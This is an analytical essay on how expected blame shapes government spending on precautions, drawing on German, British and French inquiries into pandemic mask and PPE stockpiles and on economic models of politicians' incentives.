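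The Bundesrechnungshof rejected the calculation. The 5.7 million included employees of health insurers, shops and industrial firms, who did not need masks at the rate recommended for clinics. Nobody had told these employers that the ministry was buying for them, and even nursing homes never received a year's supply. The auditors also found no record that the ministry's leaders or the cabinet had adopted the annual target during the buying. On 30 March 2020 the government's coronavirus cabinet had asked the ministry only to supplement what the states and hospitals were buying and to secure short-term supplies for hospitals and doctors' practices. On 3 June the cabinet put the health sector's maximum annual need at 6.4 billion masks, of which the federal government would buy at most 5 billion, but the purchases were already complete.

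Because there was no record that the ministry had formally adopted the annual target in March 2020, the auditors could argue that it had gone far beyond the only target its leaders had approved. If the ministry had formally adopted the annual target, the auditors would have had to show that a year's supply was unreasonable during a worldwide shortage.

Spahn accepted before the commission that one could call the purchases excessive in retrospect. But he had expected a second, third and fourth wave, and did not know whether China would resume deliveries. When the open house procedure began, the ministry had 20 million masks in stock, which he thought would last about a week. Hospital directors were calling to say their hospitals would have to close. He said his rule was that having is better than needing. He compared the masks with the gas that Germany bought at any price during the 2022 energy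 crisis because a shortage would have been worse.

Spahn also offered a rough calculation of the annual need. Three or four million health workers using two masks a day, 365 days a year, would need between 2.2 and 2.9 billion masks, far more than the auditors' benchmark but about half of what his ministry bought.

Oliver Sievers, who presented the auditors' case, argued that it made no economic sense to buy a year's supply while prices were at their peak. Martin Burgi, a professor of procurement law, objected that waiting for lower prices would have meant more deaths each day. His point is strong for the masks that hospitals needed that spring, but weaker for masks meant for the following winter, when Germany expected deliveries from its own factories under contracts for about 3.2 billion masks. Those contracts already insured the country against the later waves that Spahn feared. A second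 source had some value because the factories might have failed to deliver, but the ministry would have needed to explain why it was worth billions of euros.

The auditors denied that they were judging with hindsight, and they were mostly right. Their benchmark dates from March and April 2020, and officials had warned at the time against buying too many masks that did not meet European standards. The criticism doesn't depend on the masks having been destroyed. The files would have been just as incomplete if the factories had failed and China had stopped exporting again that autumn, even though the purchases would then have looked far-sighted.

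Politics makes other parts of the German inquiry harder to assess. In 2024 Spahn's successor, the Social Democrat Karl Lauterbach, appointed Margaretha Sudhof, a former state secretary, to investigate. She completed a report of about 170 pages in January 2025, and it became public that summer. By then Nina Warken, who belongs to Spahn's party, the Christian Democrats, headed the ministry. In its June 2025 reply the ministry declined to adopt Sudhof's conclusions, saying that she had exceeded her mandate, had left many of her sources unclear and had apparently never interviewed Spahn. The last complaint is serious if true, since he was the person she was criticising.

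At the hearing, Sudhof repeated her main recommendations. The ministry should take back the work it had handed to private contractors, including records that a private company still held when she finished. It should manage its lawsuits more professionally and stop storing leftover equipment without a plan. She also thought the office that needs equipment should not be the one to buy it, and she fully supported the auditors' criticism of the ministry's records.

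The Bundesrechnungshof advised against a large federal stockpile. It preferred to have hospitals and wholesalers hold extra masks, use the oldest first in their normal work, and replace them as they were used. Fewer masks would then expire unused, so future auditors would have less waste to criticize. The government had agreed in June 2020 to plan a national reserve, but in December 2025 it still had no legal basis for one. Spahn agreed with the auditors on this point, telling the commission that Germany was not much better prepared than it had been six years earlier.

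### Britain's £10 billion of wasted equipment

Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry published its findings on emergency purchases in July 2026. Hallett (2026), in *Module 5 Report*, found that the UK's governments had spent about £14.9 billion on personal protective equipment, such as masks, gloves and gowns, and wasted almost £10 billion of it. The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026) describes the loss as faulty or unused equipment. Fraud seems to have been a small part of the problem, since the government put its fraud losses on these purchases at £256 million, according to McKeon (2026), in *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds*.

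Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement on its *Module 5 Report* that the government had to choose between risking large sums of public money and losing vital equipment to other countries. Despite the waste, she called the government's decision to take the risk "the right choice". She said slower buying would have put health workers, care workers and the public in unacceptable danger.

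She placed most of the blame on what governments had failed to do before 2020. The emergency stockpile was short of vital items and contained large quantities of expired ones. Nobody had tested plans for buying at speed. Once the pandemic began, buyers could not easily find out how much equipment was in stock or how fast hospitals were using it. A senior official in charge of purchasing told the inquiry that he had "no expertise in PPE". Regulators classified aprons as medical devices in May 2020 and as protective equipment in August, so manufacturers didn't know at first which specifications to follow.

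Hallett also criticised the "High Priority Lane", which gave special attention to offers from suppliers with connections to ministers and officials. She found favourable treatment but no evidence of corruption in the final decisions. Choosing suppliers this way was unfair, whether or not hospitals used the masks.

The £10 billion is hard to judge because it combines write-offs of equipment that was defective, surplus or delivered too late. The defective equipment protected nobody, but the surplus gave some protection against a longer or worse pandemic, as an unused insurance policy does. If buying at risk was the right choice, part of the £10 billion was the price of that choice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's press release *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* described the waste as avoidable. Better planning would probably have prevented much of it, but even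 a well-prepared government would have ended the pandemic with some unused equipment.

Hallett's 11 recommendations call for more preparation before the next emergency. She wants the UK's governments to digitise their purchasing and distribution systems within three years, train staff for emergency buying, manage the stockpile better and support domestic manufacturers. This will require more spending, some of which will also look unnecessary if no pandemic comes for thirty years.

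The German and British reviewers both accepted that governments had to buy quickly and at high prices, but they had different evidence of what went wrong afterwards. German auditors could compare the orders with a written estimate of need. A similar comparison would have been much harder in Britain because buyers had such poor information about stocks and use. This gives officials a reason to avoid writing estimates down, since the one German officials recorded in 2020 became the main evidence against their ministry. The auditors partly offset this incentive by treating the missing records as a serious failure in itself.

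Officials may also respond to this kind of scrutiny by buying less, or by taking longer to buy. Matt Hancock, who was Britain's health secretary in 2020, warned the inquiry that its questions about procurement could have "a material consequence" for the response to future crises, according to The Independent's *Criticism of PPE contract system ‘wholly naive’, Hancock tells Covid inquiry*. Hancock was defending his own record, but if he is right, even an inquiry that approved of the decision to buy at risk could make the next health secretary more reluctant to do it.

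## Models of how expected blame changes spending on precautions

Hancock's warning assumes that ministers think about the next inquiry when deciding what to buy. If they do, even a fair inquiry can raise or lower later spending, depending on which mistakes officials expect to be blamed for.

### A simple blame model

Suppose an official expects f points of blame if she buys a precaution and nothing happens, m points if she does without it and the harm strikes, and d points if the harm strikes despite the precaution. Nobody blames her for skipping a precaution that turns out not to matter. As in the cost test, the harm has probability p without the precaution and q with it. If she wants only to keep her expected blame low, she acts when

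(1 − q)f + qd < pm.

All the numbers here are illustrative. Let p be 5%, q 1%, m 50 and d 20. Doing nothing carries expected blame of 2.5 points (5% of 50). Acting carries 0.2 points (1% of 20) for a possible failure, plus 0.99f for the 99% chance that no disaster occurs. The official therefore stops acting once f exceeds about 2.3, even though this is the precaution from the earlier example, which costs 10 million and saves 40 million on average. Criticism for waste can deter her even when it is less than a twentieth as severe as the blame for a disaster, because she will almost certainly face it if she acts.

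A stronger fear of disaster produces the opposite error. With f at 3 and m at 100, she expects about 3.2 points of blame if she acts and 5 if she does nothing, so she buys the protection. Because her calculation leaves out the price, she would also buy it at 60 million, which is 20 million more than it saves on average. Public anger about the price could stop her only if it raised f above about 4.8.

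The official may even pay for a precaution that does not reduce the risk. If m = 50 and d = 20, as before, and the risk stays at 5% with the precaution, she still prefers to act when f is below about 1.6, because having acted cuts her blame for a disaster from 50 points to 20. People who blame officials much less for a disaster because they tried to prevent it therefore encourage useless spending.

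Blaming officials for results does not have to distort their decisions. If blame were exactly proportional to the money spent or lost, f would equal the precaution's cost C, m would equal the loss L, and d would equal L + C. The official would then take the precaution when C + qL < pL, which is the cost test. For a 10 million precaution against a 1 billion loss, proportional blame would require m to be 100 times f.

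That proportion is hard to maintain for very large disasters, because a minister's punishment can't keep growing after loss of office. A 0.1% chance of losing 50 billion has the same expected cost as a 5% chance of losing 1 billion. But if m is 50 points in both cases, the expected blame for ignoring the danger is only 0.05 points for the rarer disaster, compared with 2.5 for the more likely one. Almost any criticism for waste will outweigh 0.05 points.

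Fear of blame can also distort the estimate of p. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that experts may overstate risks to protect themselves, because people punish an unexpected failure more harshly than an overestimate. It also gives a good reply to the usual defence that exaggeration is only caution: a cautious person can choose the safe option using an accurate estimate. In the illustration, if an expert doubled the estimated risk to 10%, even an official who ignored blame would buy the 60 million precaution, because removing four fifths of the risk would seem to save 80 million.

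### Firms that pay for their own precautions

A firm bears the price of a precaution itself. If c is that price, and the firm measures blame in money (lost customers, fines and damages), it acts when

c + (1 − q)f + qd < pm.

Suppose the 10 million precaution would protect the public from the same 1 billion loss, and nobody would criticise the firm for buying it, so f is zero. The firm would lose 150 million after a disaster without the precaution and 100 million after a disaster with it. Buying the precaution would cost the firm 11 million on average and doing nothing would cost 7.5 million, so it would do nothing. It would buy the precaution only if m exceeded 220 million. But the firm is much less likely than the official to overspend. It would pay 60 million only if m exceeded 1.22 billion, more than the public's entire loss.

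Blame may also not fall on the company best placed to prevent an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider whose system several competing firms use, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The model assumes the provider suffers no direct reputational loss or liability when the system causes an accident, because it does not fully control how the other firms train and deploy the system. This means m is zero for the provider. The provider can still have reason to invest in safety, because the firms that do bear the cost of accidents are willing to pay it for a safer system.

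### When voters may never learn whether action was needed

In the simple model, f and m are given. Several published models derive them from what voters or superiors can infer, which helps explain why reasonable people might blame an official for a sensible precaution.

Fishman and Klunover's *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) comes closest to the simple model. An incumbent either pays for a precaution that always prevents a disaster or does nothing. A competent incumbent knows the true probability of disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average. At the assumed cost, voters want the precaution whenever the true probability is above average.

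After the incumbent acts, voters may not find out whether the disaster was coming. For example, they can't tell whether there was a flood to stop if a floodgate blocks all the water, but they can if a little harmless water gets past it. Let y be the probability that voters don't find out.

Fishman and Klunover first consider voters who ask only whether the policy looks right given what they now know. An incumbent who does nothing survives if no disaster comes, which has probability 1 − p. One who acts survives if the danger was real, or if it was not real and nobody finds out, which together have probability p + (1 − p)y. She therefore acts when

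p > (1 − y)/(2 − y).

If the truth always comes out, she acts only when the risk of disaster is above 50%. If it comes out half the time, she acts above 33%, and if it comes out one time in ten, above 9%. If it never comes out, she acts against almost any risk. When the average risk is 5%, she does what voters want only if the truth comes out about one time in twenty. With more disclosure she protects them too little, and with less she protects them too much.

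In this model, the incumbent benefits when no disaster follows her precautions and voters cannot tell whether the precautions were needed, which is the reverse of the preparedness paradox. Voters know that a competent incumbent acts only when the risk is high, so her decision to act raises their estimate of the danger and they give her the benefit of the doubt. Voters who dislike such spending may be less generous. If they remove her whenever the need remains unproven, the risk above which she acts becomes 1/(2 − y), where y is the chance that the truth stays hidden. If y is 0.9, she would act only when the risk exceeds 91%, instead of 9%.

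Fishman and Klunover also consider voters who use the decision to judge the incumbent's competence. Judging incumbents this way leads to worse decisions. An incompetent incumbent has no private information, so she makes the same choice whatever the true risk. Suppose she always acts. A competent incumbent sometimes would not, so acting becomes a sign of incompetence, voters reject anyone who acts, and every incumbent stops acting. The only stable outcomes are that all incumbents always act or that none ever do, so a competent incumbent's private information goes unused.

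Voters who judge only the policy therefore do better on average than voters who also use it to judge the politician. The proof assumes that action and inaction are equally good at the average risk. Without that assumption, Fishman and Klunover could not show in general which kind of voter does better. Judging by results looked like a clear mistake in the laboratory, but in this model it makes a politician use what she knows.

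The incumbent in this model faces a single election. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) study voters who keep watching performance and replacing politicians. They find that good long-run results are always possible. Even where voters can never fully discipline opportunists, they eventually settle on a politician who always makes an effort. This may take a long time when the danger is rare, however. In the earlier flood example, it took about 31 years without a flood to tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk with reasonable confidence, and few politicians stay in office that long.

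### Why a career-minded official neglects rare catastrophes

Officials can underspend on prevention even if nobody ever criticises waste. Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model a policymaker who wants to keep his job and a principal, such as an electorate, who decides whether he does. The principal cannot see the policymaker's ability or actions, and infers his ability only from how things turned out.

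In equilibrium, if a crisis is rare enough, the policymaker does not prepare for it, even when it would be catastrophic and the principal would want him to. He works instead on things that benefit her when no crisis comes.

Suppose a minister can spend the year working on either flood defences or hospital waiting times. If no flood comes, shorter waiting times raise his chance of staying in office from 50% to 60%. If a flood comes, he has a 60% chance of staying in office with good defences and no chance without them. Working on the defences therefore helps his career only if the chance of a flood is above about 14%, and that threshold is the same however many people would drown. This invented example assumes the minister's chances of keeping office, whereas Fox and Van Weelden derive them from the principal's inferences.

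In this example, f is the opportunity the minister missed by building the defences. Nobody complains that they went unused, but he achieved nothing else that year.

Fox and Van Weelden attribute the neglect of preparations to the policymaker's wish to keep his job, combined with the principal's inability to see what he does. If they are right, policymakers should neglect preparations less when the public can see them. The small Democratic gain in counties with FEMA's well-publicised Project Impact is weak evidence for this.

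### Prevention as a sign of bad motives

Letting voters see the spending may not help if they distrust the reason for it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) assumes that voters don't know politicians' motives. As Hartmann describes the model, voters can see how much an incumbent spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens and what relief follows, but not how likely the disaster was. Corrupt politicians can profit from prevention projects, so they want to spend on them even when the public gains nothing.

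A simplified version with invented numbers shows how voters could reason. Suppose 20 politicians in 100 are corrupt and would always start a large flood programme. The 80 honest ones would start one only if the risk was unusually high, and 8 of them face such a risk. A voter who sees a large programme should then conclude that the politician has a 20 in 28 (71%) chance of being corrupt. The voter therefore prefers a challenger, who has only a 20% chance of being corrupt.

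Incumbents who want to stay in office anticipate this and do not start a programme, including the 8 who know that their district needs one. Voters then see low spending everywhere and cannot infer anyone's motives from it, so they have no reason to replace their incumbent.

In Gailmard and Patty's equilibrium, fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. Because incumbents avoid this punishment, election returns may contain hardly any examples of it. Healy and Malhotra found no reward for preparedness, which is consistent with this equilibrium but also with voters never noticing the spending.

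The argument depends on both the chance of private profit and the voters' ignorance of the risk. *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), an experiment by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues, varied the chance of profit. Groups of five students could contribute real money to prevent a simulated disaster. Players in the role of leader knew what prevention would cost and could exaggerate it to the others. When leaders could gain from excess contributions, the other players trusted them less and gave less. The experiment supports the general idea but not every step of Gailmard and Patty's model, because the leaders had private information about the cost of prevention, whereas the politicians in the model know more about the danger.

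Hartmann's finding that fear of corruption did not explain voters' doubts in Malawi is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. He notes that his participants knew both how corrupt each candidate was and how likely the disaster was. They did not need to infer a candidate's honesty from the candidate's spending.

Andrews suggests that politicians could win more trust by committing the money to a specific plan in advance. Her example, reported by UConn Today, is a small Oklahoma town whose mayor raised disaster-prevention funds with few details, promised a task force to work them out later, and embezzled $4 million. Ballot measures for preparedness already do something similar to what she suggests, which may be one reason voters passed most of those Gilens and colleagues counted.

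### Paying for useless prevention or waiting for proof

Governments often depend on an agency that knows more about the danger than they do and wants a larger budget. *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation* (Forand, 2015) models a principal who sets an agent's budget in each period. The agent privately knows how serious a problem is, and can either spend the money on solving it or keep the money. The problem causes random disasters, which the principal can see, until enough resources have gone into solving it.

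In equilibrium the principal has to trade off the money that a generous budget gives to agents with trivial problems against the risk that a tight budget will allow some disasters. A disaster does harm, but it also proves that the problem is real, so the principal can then pay for the repair without fear of being cheated.

Suppose five agencies each ask for 10 million to repair a dam, and only one dam is dangerous (the numbers are again invented). Funding all five repairs costs 50 million. Waiting costs 10 million for the one repair plus the damage when the dangerous dam fails. Funding all five is cheaper only if the failure would do more than 40 million of damage. If only one dam in 50 were dangerous, the failure would have to do more than 490 million of damage.

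A government in this position can be right to fund all five repairs, even though an auditor will find that four were unnecessary, or to refuse all five, even though a journalist will find that it ignored a genuine warning. It could also try to find out which warning is genuine. If it would otherwise fund all five repairs, an independent inspector who identified the dangerous dam would be worth up to 8 million per dam.

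Forand's trade-off depends on both the agent's private knowledge and his ability to keep the surplus. If agencies returned whatever they did not need, the government could fund every request and lose very little.

California's levee spending after Hurricane Katrina only partly fits this account. Experts had already called the Central Valley's levees dangerous, and the flood in New Orleans revealed nothing new about their condition. The flood may have shown Californians how much damage a levee failure could do, or it may just have caught their attention, a factor Forand's model does not include.

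### Letting the judge see actions as well as results

Fox and Van Weelden's policymaker neglects prevention partly because nobody can see what he does. Making his actions public might help, but *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) shows that publicity can also make decisions worse. In Prat's model, the agent is an expert who receives a private signal about the state of the world and either acts on it or ignores it. The principal benefits when the action suits the state, but the agent cares only about appearing able. Neither knows at the start how able the agent is.

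Prat gives an abstract example that also fits storm warnings. A storm is equally likely to hit a town or miss it, and the mayor is equally likely to be able or less able. An able mayor always recognises a storm that will hit but can only guess about one that will miss. A less able mayor guesses in both cases. Evacuating for a storm that misses is as bad as staying for one that hits.

If the residents learn only whether the decision was right, the mayor does best by following his signal, which makes him right five times in eight. If they also see what he decided, they can better judge whether he is able. The table gives the chance that a mayor is able, assuming that mayors follow their signals.

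| Decision | Storm hits | Storm misses |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Stay | 0 | 1/2 |

Evacuating never makes a mayor look worse than staying does, and it makes him look much better if the storm hits. A mayor whose signal favors staying will therefore evacuate anyway, so mayors cannot all follow their signals in equilibrium. In the remaining equilibria, every mayor makes the same choice, which is right only half the time and reveals nothing about his ability.

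Prat's example produces a lopsided pattern of blame without any irrational anger. Needless evacuations don't harm a mayor's reputation, because able mayors order them as often as others do, so f is zero. Failing to evacuate before a storm that hits ruins his reputation, because no able mayor would make that mistake. If residents instead thought able mayors were better at recognising storms that will miss, the pattern would be reversed, and mayors would be tempted not to evacuate whatever their signals showed.

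Prat also works out exactly when it helps to see the action. In the storm example, let p be the chance that the storm hits, D the average rate at which mayors detect real storms, and F their average rate of false alarms. Let s be the able mayors' advantage in detecting storms (their detection rate minus that of the others) and a their advantage in avoiding false alarms. Residents gain from seeing the decision if and only if

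p/(1 − p) × F/D ≤ a/s ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − F)/(1 − D).

In the example, able mayors are no better at avoiding false alarms, so a/s is zero, below the lower limit of 2/3. If able mayors gave false alarms 25% of the time instead of 50%, a/s and the lower limit would both be 1/2, and the condition would just hold. Mayors would then follow their signals in public too, and residents would learn more about who was able. Roughly, mayors follow their signals in public when skill shows in both kinds of decision.

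The mayor is tempted to imitate able colleagues for the sake of reputation, however much damage a storm would do, but whether the imitation is harmful depends on that damage. If staying for a storm that hits did a hundred times as much harm as a needless evacuation, the town would be better off if every mayor evacuated than if they followed such unreliable signals. Prat rules out this case by assuming that the signal is good enough to be worth following.

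Prat finds that conformism "is deterred only by the fear of failure". The more reliably people see results, the more governments can reveal about actions without encouraging conformism. He therefore expects governments to release information about decisions and consequences together, and cites Sweden, where citizens cannot obtain the working papers behind a decision until officials implement it. This is harder to do for rare dangers, because a levee built for a once-in-a-century flood may stand for decades before anyone sees whether it was needed. Until then, the public sees only the decision to build it.

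Some evidence from finance fits the model. Prat cites research in which pension funds, whose investors question managers about their strategy, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at annual returns. Other differences between the two kinds of fund may explain the gap. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) presents a related model in which stricter gatekeepers allow fewer experiments and so learn more slowly which experts to trust.

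### Facts that would test the models

Each of these models can explain underspending on prevention, and some can also explain overspending, so the level of spending alone is not enough to tell which model is right. Different findings would count against each model.

| Model | Assumption behind the result | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fishman and Klunover | A needless precaution sometimes comes to light | Officials act at the same level of risk whether or not later measurements could expose the precaution as needless |
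| Fox and Van Weelden | The principal cannot see preparations | Officials neglect visible preparations as much as hidden ones |
| Gailmard and Patty | Voters suspect private gain and do not know the risk | Voters punish extra spending just as much when the politician cannot profit from it |
| Forand | The agent knows more than the principal and can keep the surplus | Governments wait for a disaster even after independent inspectors have measured the problem |
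| Prat | The expert wants to appear able, and the principal cannot see the signal | Experts give the same advice in public as in private |

Governments sometimes invest in prevention despite the weak incentives in these models. Bussell (2025), in *Shocks and Politics*, argues that they prepare for natural hazards when the ruling elite is motivated and the state is capable, and that past exposure to hazards can help mobilise the elite. In the blame model, a remembered disaster could have this effect by raising either m or the official's own estimate of p.

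Officials also act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame they would receive. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, state legislators misjudged their constituents' priorities. They may have expected an f high enough to deter them from spending when voters' true f was close to zero. Surveys of voters alone cannot detect this error. Researchers would also have to ask officials how much blame they expect in each case and compare the answers with what those officials then buy.

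## France's mask stockpile after the swine flu inquiries

France bought large stocks of vaccine and masks for the 2009 pandemic, and critics, including the national audit court, attacked the government for the expense. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, France had too few masks to protect its health workers. Several people who ran French health policy in those years believe the criticism helped cause the shortage. If they are right, French ministers behaved like the official in the blame model who stops buying protection because she expects to be criticised for waste.

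### How the stock disappeared

France built up its mask stockpile from 2005, while preparing for a bird flu pandemic. It aimed for a billion surgical masks, mainly for patients and the people around them, and a billion respirators for health workers and others exposed to the virus at work. Planners assumed that up to 30% of the population would fall ill and that each patient would need a box of 50 masks.

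A Senate inquiry into the handling of Covid-19 put the stock at about 1.7 billion masks in 2009 (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*). Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister from 2007 to 2010, counted 2.2 billion because she had added another 500 million. The two figures may refer to different dates, since manufacturers were still delivering respirators in 2011.

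The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), the transcript of her hearing before a lower-house committee, describes what followed the swine flu outbreak. Both houses of parliament held inquiries in 2010, and Bachelot answered questions at one of them for three and a half hours. The Senate's inquiry found the government's reaction disproportionate to the danger. After the audit court referred the matter, police questioned senior officials, including her chief of staff, but nothing came of it.

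*Rapport d'information* (Borowczyk and Ciotti, 2020), the lower house's report on Covid-19, gives yearly figures for the stockpile's decline. The respirators and surgical masks disappeared at different times.

| Year | Respirators (millions) | Usable surgical masks (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 483 | 730 |
| 2014 | 308 | 758 |
| 2016 | 0.7 | 754 |
| 2018 | 0.04 | 122 |
| 2019 | 0 | 97 |

The respirators had a shelf life of three to five years. In January 2012, with about 500 million in stock, the health director (the senior civil servant for public health) proposed buying no more until 2014, and the minister's office agreed. Nobody resumed the purchases in 2014, so the stock expired.

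Most of the surgical masks had no expiry date, and the stockpile stayed above 700 million for years. A new European standard in 2014 limited how many bacteria a mask could carry, and in April 2017 the health director asked for tests of the 613 million undated masks. A Belgian laboratory reported in September 2018 that the samples had failed, mainly because they filtered bacteria badly or were hard to breathe through. The samples came from four products that made up about 80% of the undated masks. The public health agency wrote off the other 20% without testing them. That left 99 million masks, 63 million of which would expire in 2019.

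At about the same time, an expert group chaired by Jean-Paul Stahl, a professor of medicine, estimated that a pandemic affecting 30% of the population would require a billion masks. François Bourdillon, who then ran the agency, describes what followed in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. François Bourdillon* (2020). On 26 September 2018, he sent the experts' recommendations to the health director, Jérôme Salomon, and asked for a clear policy. Salomon replied on 30 October that the agency should destroy the failed masks and buy 50 million new ones, or 100 million if it could afford them. Fifty million would not even have replaced the masks about to expire. The agency placed the order in July 2019.

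Jean-Pierre Door, a member of parliament who had written the lower house's 2010 report on swine flu, put the stock in March 2020 at 117 million masks. Borowczyk and Ciotti count 118 million for adults in February, plus 44 million for children.

France also still had 362 million of the failed masks, because a fire at a chemical factory near the incinerator had interrupted their destruction. The defence procurement agency tested some in April 2020 and found that they filtered nearly as well as when they were new. The authorities eventually judged 141 million fit for the general public without reservations, though not for medical use. The 2018 write-off was therefore too sweeping if the aim was to protect the public in an emergency, but hospitals could not have relied on those masks.

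### Testimony that criticism caused the decline

Bachelot told the Assemblée nationale under oath on 1 July 2020 that the mockery and accusations against her had been so violent and unjust that she could understand if they had frightened some of her successors. She said people had perhaps concluded that doing too much was riskier than doing too little. She was guessing at other people's motives, so her oath adds little weight to this. Earlier in the hearing, she declined to say whether budget concerns had weakened France's preparations and said her successors should answer that.

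The committee's chair, Brigitte Bourguignon, had made a similar suggestion when she opened the hearing, saying that many people saw the criticism of 2009 as a possible reason the authorities later became wary of spending on prevention. Éric Ciotti, who was in charge of writing the committee's report, asked whether the criticism had led to "a form of disarmament". He and Borowczyk are firmer in their report, where they warn against underestimating the effect of the controversy.

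Some of the report's other witnesses were better placed than Bachelot to see what happened after she left. Francis Delon, who headed the government's defence and security secretariat from 2004 to 2014, said that successive ministers had come to think a politician ran less risk by doing too little than by doing too much. Didier Houssin, the health director during the swine flu outbreak, said that officials had expected congratulations for limiting deaths but were criticised for overspending. He thought this criticism played a major part in weakening France's preparations.

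In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Xavier Bertrand* (2020), Bertrand, who succeeded Bachelot, recalled a feeling after 2009 that the government had done too much at great expense and that it was time to save money. In autumn 2011 he had to defend the stockpiling agency's budget against a member of parliament who wanted cuts. His testimony is better evidence than a guess about ministers' fears, although a member of parliament can ask for cuts without any scandal.

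Agnès Buzyn, the health minister from 2017 to February 2020, told the Senate inquiry that a "trauma" from swine flu probably explained why nobody had raised the mask stocks with her. Deroche and colleagues accepted that the criticism had certainly reduced attention to masks in the early 2010s. But they found that Buzyn exaggerated when she said the subject had stayed "under the radar" for ten years. In 2018 the agency had told Salomon about the failed masks, and he had not told Buzyn.

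### Guidance, money and terrorism

Officials usually attributed the loss of the respirators to two pieces of guidance. People had found the respirators uncomfortable during the swine flu outbreak, which was a sensible reason to reconsider them. The government distributed 180 million, and 132 million came back unused. In 2011 France's public health council therefore recommended surgical masks for people such as counter staff. However, it still wanted a national stock of respirators, and it advised health workers to consider wearing them even when entering the room of a patient suspected of having a highly dangerous respiratory virus.

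The second document came from Delon's secretariat in 2013 and left each employer to decide whether to stock masks for its staff. The health ministry thought this applied to hospitals and doctors' practices too, so it stopped planning to protect their workers from the national stock. Delon and one of his successors told parliament that the guidance had never covered health workers, but another successor thought it had. Even if the ministry was right, somebody should have checked that employers were buying masks. Representatives of private hospitals, laboratories, family doctors and pharmacists said nobody had told them to buy any.

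Deroche and colleagues suspected that this reading of the guidance concealed other aims, especially saving money. Bertrand told the Assemblée nationale that everything was "a question of money, from beginning to end", and that the shortage of masks had ended up determining mask policy. The value of the whole emergency stockpile fell from €992 million at the end of 2010 to €159 million in 2019. Borowczyk suggested at Bachelot's hearing that rebuilding all the stocks in 2018 would have cost several billion euros. That seems too high, since the stockpile had been worth less than €1 billion at its peak.

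Fear of blame can reinforce the wish to save money, since a minister who expects ridicule for waste has less reason to resist a cut. But the cuts also affected products unrelated to swine flu, including antidotes, whose number in the stockpile fell by about a third between 2015 and 2019. A tight budget or general neglect explains that drop better than fear of another influenza scandal.

The fall in antidotes is also evidence against the argument that France shifted its stockpile from pandemics to terrorism. Purchases of respirators had stopped before the attacks of 2015, and the stockpile didn't gain the antidotes that a government might want after a chemical attack. Security officials concentrated on terrorism for several years after the attacks, which helps explain why planning for pandemics deteriorated. France held no influenza exercise after 2013, and one planned for 2017 took place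 only in December 2019, as a smallpox exercise.

Borowczyk and Ciotti also blame a false sense of security, which arose because France had come through a series of health crises and seemed well prepared for the next one. A count of 754 million surgical masks would have strengthened this belief until the laboratory reported its findings.

### The health director's decision in 2018

Salomon's department had decided to shrink the stock before it knew the masks had failed. In June 2018 it wrote to the agency that the target of about a billion masks was no longer justified and that the agency should look into reserving manufacturers' capacity instead. Reserving capacity could have been a reasonable way to avoid storing masks that might never be needed, if manufacturers could deliver during a worldwide shortage.

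The department never established that manufacturers could replace the stock. When it asked the industry association about French production, one company replied that it could make 8.2 million masks a month after twelve weeks' notice, but only 15% of them would go to France. At that rate, it would have needed about 60 years to supply the 900 million masks missing from the stock. Other factories existed, but the government had no agreement with them that could replace the stock. The Senate inquiry asked how the department had planned to protect the country in the meantime and received no answer.

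Of those involved in the decision, Salomon came closest to citing the fear of being blamed for waste. He told the senators that buying masks and throwing them away when they expire was no solution for officials who have to answer to the public. But he said this after the shortage, when he had a decision to defend, and it doesn't explain why he ordered so few masks. In 2011, the public health council had recommended that hospitals use the older masks in their normal work while the government replaced them, which would have reduced the waste without reducing the stock.

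An email from February 2019 suggests that Salomon was worried about the opposite criticism. The experts' report was about to become public, and he asked how it could suggest a stock of around a billion masks when the agency had not built one. He proposed rewording it to describe only the number of masks needed, and said he wanted to avoid hasty decisions that might cause difficulties, "including on the budget". Bourdillon's agency had resisted for more than a month, partly to protect the experts' independence, but Bourdillon then removed the references to a stock of a particular size.

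Deroche and colleagues, who published these exchanges, concluded that Salomon had interfered to protect his earlier decision. In the blame model, he was trying to reduce m, the blame for a disaster that happens when the precaution hasn't been taken. Buying more masks would have reduced the danger itself, but it would have cost money, while rewording the report cost nothing.

### How much fear of blame can explain

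The timing of purchases only partly supports the idea that fear of ridicule was the main cause, since such fear should have reduced purchases most in the years just after 2010. Respirators partly fit this pattern, because the pause in buying them began in 2012. Surgical masks don't fit it, because Jean-Yves Grall, the health director from 2011 to 2013, ordered 100 million of them and was still aiming for a billion. Marisol Touraine, the minister from 2012 to 2017, said she had rejected proposals for a smaller stock. The decision not to rebuild the stock came eight years after the inquiries, and the letters and emails about it in the Senate report are about budgets and expert advice, with no mention of the swine flu controversy.

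France lost about 1.6 billion masks between 2009 and the end of 2018: roughly 700 million respirators that expired, 270 million surgical masks lost by 2012, and 613 million surgical masks written off in 2018. Fear of blame cannot have caused masks to fail a laboratory test, though it may have discouraged officials from replacing them. It could have mattered most for the respirators, which were a little under half of the total, but the new guidance and the masks' unpopularity in 2009 also gave officials reasons to stop buying those. Fear of blame probably made the savings easier to accept, but the evidence does not show it was the main cause of the decline.

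Bachelot pointed out that Britain had ordered far more vaccine than France's 94 million doses without a similar scandal. Yet Britain's emergency stockpile was also in poor condition by 2020. So a stockpile can decay without a public outcry over waste, although one comparison cannot show how much the outcry in France contributed to the decay there.

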